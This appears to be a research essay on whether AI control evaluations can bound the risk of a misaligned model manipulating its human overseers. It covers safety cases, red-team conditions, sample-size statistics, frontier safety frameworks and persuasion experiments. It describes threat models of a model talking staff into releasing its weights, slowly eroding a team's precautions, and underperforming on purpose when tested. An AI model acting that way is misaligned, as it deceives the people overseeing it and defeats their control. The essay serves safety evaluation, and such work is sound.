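# Can AI control evaluations bound manipulation when models persuade better than their red teams?

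## What a control evaluation claims about manipulation

AI control is the branch of AI safety research that studies how to get useful work out of an AI system that might be working against the people who run it. Its main test is the control evaluation, in which a red team of people or AI systems plays the part of a hostile system and tries to get past the safeguards, while testers record how often it succeeds. If the best attack in the test almost never works, the developer can argue that the real system would almost never do harm, even if it were hostile.

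Most early work on control dealt with systems that write code, where the worry is that the system will hide a flaw in a program. A hostile system can also manipulate the people who read its work, approve its changes and decide what it may access. Manipulation means influencing people by deceiving them or exploiting their weaknesses, rather than by giving them reasons they can inspect. A control evaluation can bound that risk only if the red team manipulates people at least as well as the model does.

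### Safety cases

A control evaluation provides evidence for a safety case, which is a structured argument that a particular system in a particular use poses acceptably low risk. Six British industries already used safety cases when *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adapted them to advanced AI. This version concerns catastrophes, such as billions of dollars of damage or thousands of deaths. The developer has to show that the probability of a catastrophe over a stated period of use is below a stated threshold, such as 0.1%. A regulator or an industry committee then judges the case.

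Clymer and colleagues sort arguments that an AI system is safe by what prevents the harm, and they illustrate the first three with a robber and a diamond. An inability argument is that the system lacks the skill to do the harm in any realistic setting, like an infant robber who could not steal the diamond from an open table. A control argument is that the system could do the harm if left alone but safeguards would stop it, like an able robber in jail. A trustworthiness argument is that the system would not try, like a robber who is free and able but honest. The fourth argument, deference, is that credible AI advisers vouch for the system. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move through these in order as systems grow more powerful, because each of the earlier arguments stops working at some level of ability.

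In *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI*, Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues (2025) apply inability, control and trustworthiness arguments to manipulation. They consider an AI company that uses its own model internally, and harms such as an employee helping the model copy its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) to an outside server. Writing in July 2025, they thought it unlikely that existing systems could carry out an advanced manipulation attack, so a developer could still rely on an inability argument. They did not expect this to last, because persuasive ability had been rising with model size. They also judged the available evidence for trustworthiness too weak to support a safety case by itself, so developers would need control arguments from the time inability no longer holds until that evidence is strong enough.

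Companies now use the form in earnest. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists safety cases among the new processes that slow its releases.

### Why people are part of the system

A safety case covers what Clymer and colleagues call the macrosystem, which includes the AI models, the ordinary software and the humans whose work keeps the system safe, such as contractors who review flagged outputs. An overseer is a person whose approval, review or report stands between an AI system and a harmful outcome. Dassanayake and colleagues point out that employees still make the final decisions when AI is used internally. A model that persuades an overseer to widen its access does not need to break the access system, which will still work as designed.

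Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals of its own. One premise was that humans under the company's default oversight cannot cause severe harm, and from this the safety case inferred that an AI under similar oversight would need the stealth of the most skilled humans to do so. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that the premise was supported by an analogy with past employees, without case studies or data. It also gives counterexamples. In July 2024, one faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows machines. In August 2012, one bad code deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. These cases show that a single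 change can do great damage if ordinary controls let it through, but neither involved an AI system or manipulation, so they don't show how easily a model could persuade an overseer.

### What the test consists of

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes a control evaluation in which the red team fine-tunes or prompts a model to attempt a harmless proxy for the real harm, and the testers observe how far it gets. Dassanayake and colleagues adapt a five-phase procedure to manipulation. The developer specifies the safeguards, builds an imitation of the workplace, has the red team build a substitute for the model (usually by training one to manipulate), runs the test, and extrapolates from the result to real use.

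A control evaluation for manipulation also uses a stand-in for the overseer, who can be a study participant, a staff member or a simulated person. The stand-in and the substitute work together on realistic tasks, such as debugging code or interpreting an experiment, while the substitute tries to manipulate the stand-in.

The chance of harm from manipulation is the chance that the model attempts it multiplied by the chance that it succeeds if it tries. A control evaluation deliberately sets the first number to one and estimates the second. This overstates the risk from a well-behaved model, but the developer doesn't have to prove that the model is well behaved.

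### Four conditions for an upper bound

A control argument has two steps. The developer shows that the success rate in the test is below the acceptable level, and then that the rate in the test is an upper bound on the rate in real use, meaning a figure that the true risk does not exceed. Counting settles the first step, within statistical error. For the second, Dassanayake and colleagues set four conditions:

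1. The test setting is no safer than the real one. Testers can arrange this by leaving out protections that the real workplace has, or by giving the substitute more ways to reach people than the model will have.
2. The stand-ins are no harder to manipulate than the most susceptible employee. An average will not do, because the model may need only one person to give way. Participants who guess the purpose of the study may also be more guarded than they would be at work.
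3. The red team is at least as capable as the model. The developer can help it along with inside knowledge of the safeguards or private information about the stand-ins, and should document which attacks it tried.
4. The extrapolation to deployment is conservative. It has to allow for conditions that change after the test and for a model that adapts to the safeguards, or else leave a margin wide enough to absorb both.

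A little notation shows how the conditions fit together. Write s(attacker, target, setting) for the probability that an attack ends in the unacceptable outcome. The developer needs this chain to hold:

s(model, overseers, real) ≤ s(model, overseers, test) ≤ s(model, stand-ins, test) ≤ s(red team, stand-ins, test)

Testers measure only the risk of a red team manipulating stand-ins for the overseers in a test, but the risk that matters is of the model manipulating the real overseers in the workplace. For the measured risk to bound the real one, the risk must not rise when the model replaces the red team, then when the real overseers replace the stand-ins, and then when the workplace replaces the test. Conservative extrapolation covers anything these steps leave out, such as changes to the workplace after the test.

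Some of these conditions are harder to meet than others. A developer can remove protections from the test without knowing how well the model manipulates people. Finding stand-ins as pliable as the most pliable employee is difficult, but researchers can study the employees. The condition on the red team requires a comparison with the model at full strength, which is uncertain. Having the model itself play the attacker might not resolve this, because a model with something to hide could perform below its ability.

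### A lock and a poor locksmith

Suppose a shopkeeper wants to know whether a new kind of lock will keep burglars out, and hires a locksmith to attack it. The locksmith tries a hundred of the locks and opens none. By the usual statistics, the shopkeeper can be 95% confident that this locksmith's success rate is below about 3%. But if he is bad at picking locks, a good burglar might open forty in a hundred, and the shopkeeper couldn't tell that from the test results. More tests with the same locksmith wouldn't help, because a thousand failures would lower the figure to about 0.3% and only make the shopkeeper more confident in the wrong conclusion.

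Schneier writes in *Schneier's Law* that anyone can design a cipher that he himself cannot break, and people who do so tend to mistakenly offer their own failure as proof of its strength. He suggests asking what the person vouching for the system has broken before. For a red team that reports no successful manipulation, the equivalent question is whether anyone has seen it manipulate people successfully elsewhere.

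The London locksmith Joseph Bramah put a real lock of this kind, a padlock, in his shop window and offered 200 guineas to whoever could make an instrument that would open it. Linda Hall Library's *Joseph Bramah* (2022) dates the lock to 1790 and Science Museum Group's *Bramah padlock and key* to 1801, so it had resisted for at least half a century when the American locksmith Alfred Charles Hobbs opened it in August 1851. Hobbs needed 51 hours, spread over 16 days, and very specialised tools. According to Linda Hall Library, the firm's reputation rose, if anything. That seems right, because decades in a window had shown only that nobody able to open the lock had yet turned up, and Hobbs gave the owners a useful estimate of what an excellent attacker would need.

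In machine learning, the gap between weak and strong attackers has closed much faster. Shah and colleagues recount how numerous papers at a 2018 conference used variants of one method, obfuscated gradients, to defend image classifiers against inputs altered to fool them. The method hides the information an attacker uses to improve such an input. By another conference a few months later, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had built better attacks. Seven of the defences they examined relied on obfuscated gradients, and the new attacks fully defeated six and partly defeated the seventh. Shah and colleagues conclude that stress tests are better at establishing weaknesses than guarantees.

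### The concession about expert-level models

Hobbs was a person a lock company could hire. A developer whose red team is too weak can likewise look for people who are better at manipulation, but only until the model is as good as the best of them.

Dassanayake and colleagues concede that once a system's abilities are comparable to those of human experts, it becomes difficult to justify the claim that the red team's attacks are an upper bound on the model's. They expect control arguments eventually to fail for sufficiently advanced systems, at which point a developer would have to argue that the system is trustworthy. Clymer and colleagues had already pointed out that any red team will miss some strategies, so its members have to argue that they are "sufficiently competitive" with the system. Shah and colleagues likewise expect inability and control arguments to be insufficient for highly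 capable systems. All three groups recommend control arguments, so their concession carries more weight than it would from a critic.

The control argument depends on how the model's skill at manipulation compares with the red team's, which may differ from how they compare at other tasks. A model could write code far better than its testers and still be a clumsy manipulator, and the argument would survive. A model could also be better than its testers at manipulation but not at coding, and experiments in which models out-persuaded paid human persuaders make this possibility hard to dismiss. The red team's inside knowledge of the safeguards makes up for some lack of skill, but how much is an empirical question, and a developer who relies on that knowledge has to show that it is enough.

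### Why manipulation is harder to test than code

A team that tests for sabotage in code can run the same attack against the same automatic monitor thousands of times for little more than the cost of computing. A manipulation test needs a person as its target. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, stress that an attempt succeeds only if a human changes their view, so a benchmark that scores only the model's text cannot measure success. Simulating people is cheaper, but the result then depends on how faithful the simulation is.

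Trials with people are slow, and participants are hard to reuse. Akbulut and colleagues debriefed theirs at the end of the experiments with a video, a text and a compulsory quiz. Ethics requires some kind of debriefing, but afterwards participants know what to look for. Trials would also need many participants. As an example of a passing result for an inability test, Dassanayake and colleagues suggest 99% confidence that the model succeeds less than 0.1% of the time on each task. Even if every attempt failed, that would take about 4,600 independent attempts per task, since 0.999^4,600 is about 0.01. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies with 10,101 participants, of whom roughly two thirds talked to the model. At one conversation each, that would be enough for one task and part of a second.

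Testers cannot really blackmail or threaten a volunteer, so Dassanayake and colleagues expect that trials of bribery, blackmail and coercion would probably need an AI system as the target.

It can also be hard to tell whether an attack took place. A flaw planted in a program stays there, and an expert can find it later. Dassanayake and colleagues note that an attempt to steer a decision may look no different from helpful assistance. It may also be spread over many conversations, each innocent on its own. An overseer who approves something after talking to the model might have approved it anyway, so studies of persuasion compare groups. Akbulut and colleagues gave a control group cards with one-sided information instead of a conversation, and counted only the difference between the groups as the model's effect. A control evaluation can avoid some of this trouble by testing for an approval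 that no well-informed overseer would give, so that each approval counts as a failure, but real decisions are seldom so clear.

### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion is changing what someone believes or does through communication, by fair or unfair means. Akbulut and colleagues use "manipulation" for the unfair kind, which bypasses the listener's scrutiny by misrepresenting information or exploiting biases, whereas rational persuasion offers facts and reasons and succeeds only if they survive that scrutiny. They treat deception as a type of manipulation, but not coercion, which forcibly restricts a person's choices. Dassanayake and colleagues use the word more broadly to include bribes, threats, and arguments that appeal to seemingly valid reasons, provided the system uses them to steer employees towards an outcome that harms them or the company.

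Most of the evidence concerns persuasion, largely because experiments can observe it. A researcher asks a participant for an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, lets them talk to a model, and asks again. The difference shows that the participant's opinion changed, but not whether good reasons or a trick changed it. For this reason, Akbulut and colleagues call their outcome measure "persuasive efficacy", even though they set out to study manipulation.

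To study how the models persuaded people, the researchers had to analyze the transcripts separately, using an AI judge to look for eight manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt. In conversations about public policy, a model instructed to use these cues did so in 30.3% of its responses, compared with 8.8% for a model given only a goal. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in their effect on participants. The version told to use the cues was more effective on some measures in finance and health, so the cues can have an effect, but they are a poor guide to how much a model will influence people.

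The broad measure is more useful for an upper bound. An overseer who approves a harmful change has failed as a safeguard, whether the model lied to her or gave her a true but one-sided account. A system that can use any means, and chooses sensibly among them, should also do at least as well as one limited to fair argument, so results on fair persuasion are a lower bound on what it could achieve. Almost none of these experiments test bribes or threats, so a safety case that covers manipulation in the broad sense of Dassanayake and colleagues needs separate evidence about them.

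## Stating the claim and the risk it allows

"This model will not manipulate our staff" is too vague to test, because two people could watch the same trial and disagree about whether it had come true. The National Research Council, in *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), argued that no system is dependable in all respects and under all conditions, so a claim of dependability must be explicit to be useful. For manipulation, that means naming the harmful act, the people who might commit it, the channels through which the model can reach them, the period, and the probability the developer will tolerate. For example:

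> Over twelve months of internal use, there is a less than 1% chance that anything the model communicates to the company's 1,000 staff, in chat, code review or shared documents, leads one of them to release the model's weights without authorisation.

### Choosing what to count

The harm in this claim is an act, such as approving a change, disclosing a secret or granting access. Testers can count acts because each one either happens or doesn't. Most persuasion experiments measure opinions, and a shift in opinion is hard to convert into risk. An average shift of ten points on a 100-point scale might change no decisions or many, depending on how close people already were to saying yes. An employee can also do the harmful thing without changing her mind, if the model bribes or threatens her.

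Some manipulation happens too gradually to count as a single event. Dassanayake and colleagues describe a model that earns credibility through useful work and slowly shifts a team's culture until people see precautions as obstacles. A claim can still cover this if it defines failure as the act that the manipulation eventually leads to, such as someone granting the model access, regardless of how many small changes in attitude came first.

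The exposed group includes more than the people who can commit the act. A model might convince a junior researcher, who then makes an honest request to a manager who trusts him. A claim that covers only the manager's conversations with the model misses this route.

The list of channels also has to be complete, and it is easy to miss one. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, describe a developer who assured assessors that a program did not depend on satellite positioning signals and had been written to avoid them. The assessors switched on a jammer, and the program soon stopped working as intended. For a language model, the overlooked channel might be a comment in a file or a memory feature that carries personal details from one conversation to the next.

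The right unit for measuring failures depends on how the system can fail. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) suggest a failure rate over time for a system that continuously controls something dangerous, and a probability of failure on demand for one that acts only when called on, such as a reactor's emergency shutdown system. They think a rate per flight may be more sensible than a rate per hour for aircraft flight controls, which are most likely to fail dangerously at take-off and landing. An overseer who rules on access requests resembles the shutdown system, so the natural measure is failures per request. The company's directors will probably want a figure per year, so someone has to convert one into the other, and that conversion matters a great deal.

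### Two example thresholds

Dassanayake and colleagues give two example targets for a developer. The first is a probability of at most one in a million per year that the model copies its own weights out of the company. The second is a success rate below 0.1% per task, at 99% confidence, as the passing result for an inability test.

The yearly figure measures an outcome across the whole company and every route the model might take, including hacking, so manipulation can use up only part of it. The per-task figure measures the model's ability in one test attempt and, unlike the yearly figure, comes with a confidence level.

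Passing the second test is therefore weak evidence that a model meets the first limit. Suppose that exactly 0.1% of attempts succeed and that every success leads to the loss of the weights. A model that made 1,000 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. It could make only one attempt every thousand years without exceeding a risk of one in a million per year. A developer who wants to use both numbers needs other evidence to connect them, such as evidence that the model seldom attempts manipulation or that a persuaded employee could not release the weights alone.

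### How many attempts a test needs

The sample sizes follow from a short calculation. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no successes in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would be just surprising enough to rule out. For 95% confidence, that means a clean run with a probability of 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

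*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) gives this formula for small medical trials in which no one has the side effect of interest. When p is small, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e^(−np), and e^(−3) is about 0.05, so the 95% bound is close to 3/n, which is known as the "rule of three". At 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

A few trials can be enough to rule out a high rate. Carter and Woolson give the example of a cancer drug that damages the hearing of up to 31% of patients. If seven patients receive an additional protective treatment and none loses hearing, the investigators can be 90% confident that the rate with the treatment is below 31%. Lower rates take more trials to rule out, and the limit of 0.1% at 99% confidence requires 4,603 attempts without a success.

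The figure of 4,603 attempts assumes that none succeed. If one does, the tester needs about 6,600 attempts to support the same claim. An acceptable model will often produce at least one success. A model that succeeds once in 2,000 attempts, half the permitted rate, has only a 10% chance of getting through 4,603 attempts without a success. To have a 90% chance, its true rate would need to be about one in 44,000. A developer who plans for only the minimum number of attempts will therefore probably fall short of supporting the claim unless the model is far safer than the claim requires.

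For this kind of arithmetic, Ladkin and Littlewood require that testers detect every failure and raise no false alarms, and that the test inputs have the same distribution as the inputs in use. They require identical distributions, not just similar ones, because a single unusual input, such as a combination that puts the software into maintenance mode, can cause failures that could not be predicted from the test record. Conversations between a model and its overseers will never meet that standard exactly. The conservative conditions for a control argument are meant to remove the need for it by making the test harder than real use.

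### From a yearly limit to a single exchange

An exchange here is one message and the model's reply. If a company's 1,000 staff each have ten exchanges a day with the model on 250 working days a year, they have 2.5 million exchanges a year. A model disposed to manipulate people could try in any of them.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli give the formula for converting a probability limit over a period into a limit per input. If P is the tolerated probability for the period and N is the number of inputs, the limit per input is −ln(1 − P)/N, which is nearly P/N when P is small. With 2.5 million exchanges a year, a yearly limit of one in a million allows a success probability of 4 in 10 trillion per exchange. A yearly limit of 1%, which few people would accept for a catastrophe, allows only 4 in a billion.

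| Limit on success per attempt | Clean attempts needed, 95% confidence | Clean attempts needed, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 4 in a billion (1% a year) | about 750 million | about 1.15 billion |
| 4 in 10 trillion (one in a million a year) | about 7.5 trillion | about 11.5 trillion |

No study with human participants can run as many attempts as the last two rows require. If each person took part once, 750 million attempts would need more than twice the population of the United States. The company would take 300 years to accumulate that many exchanges, and three million years to accumulate enough for the stricter limit. The calculation also treats exchanges as independent, which they aren't when the same two parties work together for months.

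Most exchanges are harmless, since someone asking for help with a spreadsheet is in no position to release the weights. The most useful thing a developer can do is therefore to limit the number of decisions that could release them. Suppose the weights can leave only through one of 50 decisions a year. A yearly limit of 1% then allows a risk of about 0.02% per decision, which about 15,000 clean trials would support at 95% confidence. That would be a very large study but not an absurd one, as Akbulut and colleagues recruited about 10,000 people for theirs. The stricter limit of one in a million would still need about 150 million trials. To rely on the figure of 50, the developer has to show that no other decisions could release the weights, and the trials have to include any influence the model could have built up beforehand through all its other exchanges.

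### The same problem in safety-critical software

Aircraft engineers faced these numbers decades ago. Regulators wanted fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, and manufacturers were handing more of the flying to software. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini asked what a tester could conclude from a program that had run for a time without failing. They derived a rule for an observer with no other reason for confidence. After t₀ hours without failure, the chance of a further t hours without failure is t₀/(t₀ + t). A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure therefore has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. To have even odds of a billion hours without failure, the tester must first observe a billion hours without failure, which would take about 114,000 years.

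By the same rule, a company whose staff had worked with a model for one year without an incident could give only even odds of a second such year. It would need 99 years without an incident to put the next year's risk at 1%. Anyone more confident is relying on other evidence. Littlewood and Strigini showed that an observer who can test a system for only a thousand hours, but wants even odds that it will run for a million without failing, must more or less believe in those odds before testing starts.

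A good record with earlier products doesn't supply it either. If a method has succeeded n times out of n, the same kind of reasoning gives it a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of succeeding again. Ten earlier models with no known manipulation would give the next one an 11 in 12 chance of also having none, assuming it is no more persuasive than the last.

Butler and Finelli of NASA reached the same conclusion in the same year. They calculated that a system allowed one chance in a billion of failing during a ten-hour flight would need an expected test time of over a million years with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

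Faster computers have since removed some of the difficulty for software, because engineers can simulate very long periods of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept this but point out that other doubts then dominate, such as whether the simulation and the program that judges the results can be trusted. Simulated employees could similarly make a billion trials feasible, but the claim would then depend on how closely they resemble real employees.

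Safety guidelines have taken at least two approaches to requirements that no test can confirm. The certification guidelines for airliner software dropped numerical requirements for software errors and called for good practice and documentation instead. Littlewood and Strigini thought this insufficient, since good practice doesn't guarantee a very low failure rate. British nuclear regulators' guidelines did not let anyone assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, however good it looked, so a plant that needed greater reliability had to get it from separate safety mechanisms.

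The nuclear rule seems the better model for manipulation. A safety case could cap the resistance it credits to an overseer at what trials can show, perhaps 99.9% per attempt, and require the rest of the protection to come from barriers that don't depend on her judgement. The number would need its own justification. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that people cited them for a fixed limit of one in 10,000 or 100,000, when they had argued only that every kind of evidence can support claims only up to some limit, which depends on the system.

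### What current frameworks ask for

The main existing policies treat manipulation mostly as something that customers might use a model to do to the public, so a developer may not be able to take the tolerated probability from them.

Google DeepMind added a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation in September 2025 (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*). A model that reaches such a level could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if nobody took precautions. Under version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the manipulation level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and severe harm could reasonably result. The company calls the level exploratory and gives no number for "substantially" or for the harm. The definition also combines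 beliefs with behaviour, so a tester would have to decide which to count.

The level is in the framework's section on misuse, where Google DeepMind requires safeguards on use only for external releases. It considers its ordinary controls, such as background checks and access restrictions, sufficient against misuse by insiders. These are sensible precautions against a dishonest employee, but they do much less when the model has deceived an honest one.

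A separate level in the same framework, for "stealth and situational awareness", comes closer. It applies when a model can get round basic oversight well enough that Google DeepMind can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control. At this level, the company does assess high-risk internal uses, such as building security infrastructure. The definition doesn't mention persuasion, though it would cover a model talking an overseer into an approval. But this is one of the framework's lower, "tracked" levels, which call for a risk assessment without a full safety case, and it has no numerical limit.

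The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) includes a safety and security chapter for the most capable models. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, providers must always assess four risks, including harmful manipulation and loss of control, and decide for themselves whether the level of risk is acceptable. The definition of harmful manipulation, which European Partnership for Democracy (2025) quotes, refers to the targeting of "large populations or high-stakes decision-makers". An employee who controls access to a frontier model's weights is arguably a high-stakes decision-maker, but the definition uses the word "enabling", which suggests a person using the model as a tool to manipulate others.

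OpenAI once had a persuasion threshold that was closer to a testable claim because it concerned action. The first version of its Preparedness Framework, as Zvi Mowshowitz quotes it in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, set the "critical" level at content that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest. The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), does not include persuasion among its three tracked categories. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader matter for society and regulators. Mowshowitz agreed that much of the answer to persuasion has to come from society, but did not think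 this excused OpenAI from tracking it.

Of those three measures, only the rules for model behaviour might protect an OpenAI engineer from an OpenAI model, and a control evaluation assumes that the model is ignoring them. OpenAI has since covered manipulation again in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which, like the European code, has separate parts on harmful manipulation and loss of control. A model that persuades an overseer to grant it access falls under both parts, so a developer has to decide which assessment will cover that case.

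## Measuring manipulation in short sessions

A developer who can't get a number from the frameworks has to measure how well the model can manipulate people. Most experiments on this are single-session tests, in which a volunteer talks with a model for a few minutes and then makes a choice.

### How a single-session test works

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model can talk people into supporting a policy. Each volunteer first rates their support from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigns the volunteers to two groups. One group talks with a model that has a hidden instruction to argue for the policy. The control group does something else, such as talking with the same model about another subject or reading a text about the policy. Everyone then rates their support again and decides whether to make a sacrifice, such as donating part of their payment to a campaign.

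Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything except the conversation, so a difference too large to be chance must come from the conversation. Comparing people's ratings before and after isn't enough, because some people change their answer just from thinking about the question for ten minutes. The first rating is still useful because it shows which side each person started on, though it may also reveal the purpose of the study.

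The effect is the difference between the groups. If 49% of the people who talked with the model change sides, and 31% of the control group do, the effect is 18 percentage points. Researchers often report an odds ratio instead. The odds of changing sides are 49 to 51 in the first group and 31 to 69 in the second, and dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of about 2.1. A ratio of 1 means no difference. The same ratio could describe a rise from 10 to 21 in a million, so it is hard to interpret without the underlying rates.

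### Google DeepMind's nine studies

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind followed this plan in nine studies published in March 2026. They tested Gemini 3 Pro on 3,590 people in the UK, 3,749 in the US and 2,762 in India, with separate studies on public policy, finance and health in each country.

About a third of the participants read one-sided cards. The others had at least five exchanges with a model that had a covert goal. The model was told either to use manipulative cues or to avoid deceiving people and inventing misinformation.

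In the policy studies, participants considered a national issue, such as farm subsidies in India, and could then sign a petition and give part of a bonus ($3 in the US) to a non-profit organisation. In the finance studies, they divided an imaginary $1,000 between a safe fund and a risky one, and could then ask to see a financial adviser and stake a further $1 bonus on their strategy. In the health studies, they chose between a stronger, riskier food supplement and a milder one, and could then ask for a health adviser or trade some of their bonus for a trial supply. The researchers had invented the organisations, funds and supplements, but participants believed they were real.

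Akbulut and colleagues measured efficacy in four ways, two for beliefs and two for behaviour. A belief counted as strengthened if the person started neutral or on the model's side and moved at least half the remaining distance to that end of the scale. It counted as flipped if the person started on the other side and crossed the midpoint. The behavioural measures were whether the person took a free action, such as signing a petition, and whether they took one that cost money. The researchers measured propensity, the rate of manipulative cues, only in the policy conversations, where they had checked the AI judge's accuracy.

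The percentages below come from the counts that Akbulut and colleagues published. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the cards.

| Subject and outcome | Cards | Model with a goal only | Model told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: belief strengthened | 47% | 55%* | 56%* |
| Policy: belief flipped | 31% | 46%* | 49%* |
| Policy: signed petition | 34% | 39%* | 40%* |
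| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: belief strengthened | 17% | 42%* | 49%* |
| Finance: belief flipped | 35% | 62%* | 65%* |
| Finance: asked for adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
| Finance: staked bonus | 52% | 60%* | 62%* |
| Health: belief strengthened | 58% | 50%* | 59% |
| Health: belief flipped | 46% | 41% | 55%* |
| Health: asked for adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Health: paid for trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

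In the policy studies, the effect shrank as the action required more commitment. The version told to manipulate raised the share of flipped beliefs by 18 percentage points, petition signatures by 7 and donations by less than 3. Finance doesn't fit this pattern, because people staked their bonus more often after talking with the model but were not significantly more likely to ask for a free adviser. Staking the bonus shows confidence in whatever strategy the person ended up with, so some of that increase may come from people the model made more confident in their own choice.

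The lack of a significant effect on donations doesn't show that the model had no effect. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly zero to a rise of 5 points, so an upper bound should use the 5. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends equivalence tests here. The tester decides in advance how large an effect would matter and claims safety only if the data rule out anything larger. It also recommends studies large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would be a safety concern, because missing a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm.

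Although the version told to manipulate used far more manipulative cues, the two versions differed significantly on only three of the twelve outcomes, all of which measured beliefs. The largest gap was in health, where 55% of people flipped with the manipulative version and 41% with the other. A red team therefore can't assume that the most openly manipulative attack is the strongest, and should try several kinds and report the most successful. Both versions were also less hostile than the researchers could have made them. Ethics limited how adversarial the model could be with real participants, which is partly why the researchers also ran conversations with simulated ones.

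### Choosing the comparison

When the model was told to manipulate, its odds ratio for strengthening beliefs, relative to the cards, was 4.8 in finance, 1.5 in policy and 1.0 in health. Yet the share of people whose belief strengthened after talking to it was lowest in finance, at 49%, and highest in health, at 59%. Much of the difference in odds ratios comes from the cards, which strengthened the beliefs of 17% of readers in finance and 58% in health. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the health cards may have worked well because they looked like reviews from a focus group.

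An overseer wouldn't normally read one-sided cards at work. If the control material is persuasive, subtracting its effect removes some of the influence that a safety case needs to count. A better control would be an ordinary review of the same request, with the overseer's usual documents and tools and no model trying to sway her.

Even with a perfect control, the difference between groups is only a minimum for the share of people whose decision depended on the model. In the policy studies, 49% flipped after talking with the manipulative version and 31% after reading the cards, so with a perfect control, at least 18% flipped only because of the model. More may have, because some people who would have flipped after reading the cards may not have flipped after talking with the model, while others flipped in their place. At the extreme, all 49% might have flipped only because of the model. The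 experiment can't show how many did, since nobody went through both conditions.

The raw rate, here 49%, is a safe upper bound because the model can't have caused more flips than there were. This bound is very cautious when many people would have said yes anyway. It is only slightly cautious if the test asks for something that hardly anyone would approve without manipulation, because the control rate is then close to zero and subtracting it changes little.

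### From supplements to source code

Google DeepMind tested a version of its model that had a goal but no instruction to manipulate. In health, this version did no better than a set of cards, and did worse on one measure. In finance, it flipped 62% of people, against 35% for the cards. Testing only health would have missed the finance result. King (2026) concludes in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, Google DeepMind's summary of the work, that success in one domain does not predict success in another.

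The model's behaviour may be part of the reason. Participants rated the goal-only version's knowledge at 2.8 out of 5 in health and 4.3 in policy, and found it more repetitive on health. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that its safety training made it stick closely to the information in its instructions when the subject was medical. If a low score comes from restraint on one subject, the developer has no reason to expect the same restraint when the subject is a software update.

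A low score on health or politics is therefore weak evidence of whether the model could persuade an engineer to grant access or approve a code change. The engineer knows more about her subject than most volunteers know about supplements, and she can check what the model tells her, whereas the policy participants could not leave the browser window. These differences should make her harder to manipulate. But she may depend on the model for much of her work and approve dozens of its changes a day, and a plausible technical reason may move her more than an appeal to fear. The nine studies don't show which of these factors matters most, so even the finance result isn't an upper bound on how well the model could manipulate her.

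Vaccaro and colleagues propose a way to use harmless substitutes for dangerous tasks. Researchers would map tasks by similarity and show that results on a substitute predict results on other tasks nearby before relying on it. Vaccaro and colleagues give an R² above 0.25 as an example of strong prediction, which means that results on the substitute explain more than a quarter of the variation in the other results. That may be enough for choosing what to test next, but it leaves up to three quarters of the variation unexplained, which is far too much for an upper bound. Testing the decision itself would be more direct, for example by having engineers handle mock access requests in their usual review software.

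Results also varied by country. Participants in India were more likely than those in Britain or the US to take the free and paid actions in policy and health, even though fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. Belief and behavioural measures can therefore rank two populations in opposite orders. These comparisons pool people who talked with the model and people who read cards, so they don't show that the model was more persuasive in India.

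### Benchmarks without human targets

Researchers have also built automated benchmarks in which one model talks to another and a third scores the conversation. For *CogManip*, Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026) used a language model to help write 1,000 scenarios covering emotional support, consumer advice, life planning, civic questions and decisions where the rules are unclear. In each scenario, the model under test has a hidden objective and talks for four turns with a simulated user who has a set personality and weaknesses. An AI judge then scores the conversation from 0 to 10 on each of 15 manipulation strategies, such as fabrication, flattery and false urgency.

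Yue and colleagues ran 13 models through every scenario. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged more than 30 out of 150 points for manipulation, significantly more than the other nine. All four also rank high on general ability. GPT-5.4 has similar ability but scored lower on manipulation, so ability alone doesn't determine how manipulative a model will be. These results are useful information about propensity, and collecting as much data with human volunteers would take 13,000 conversations.

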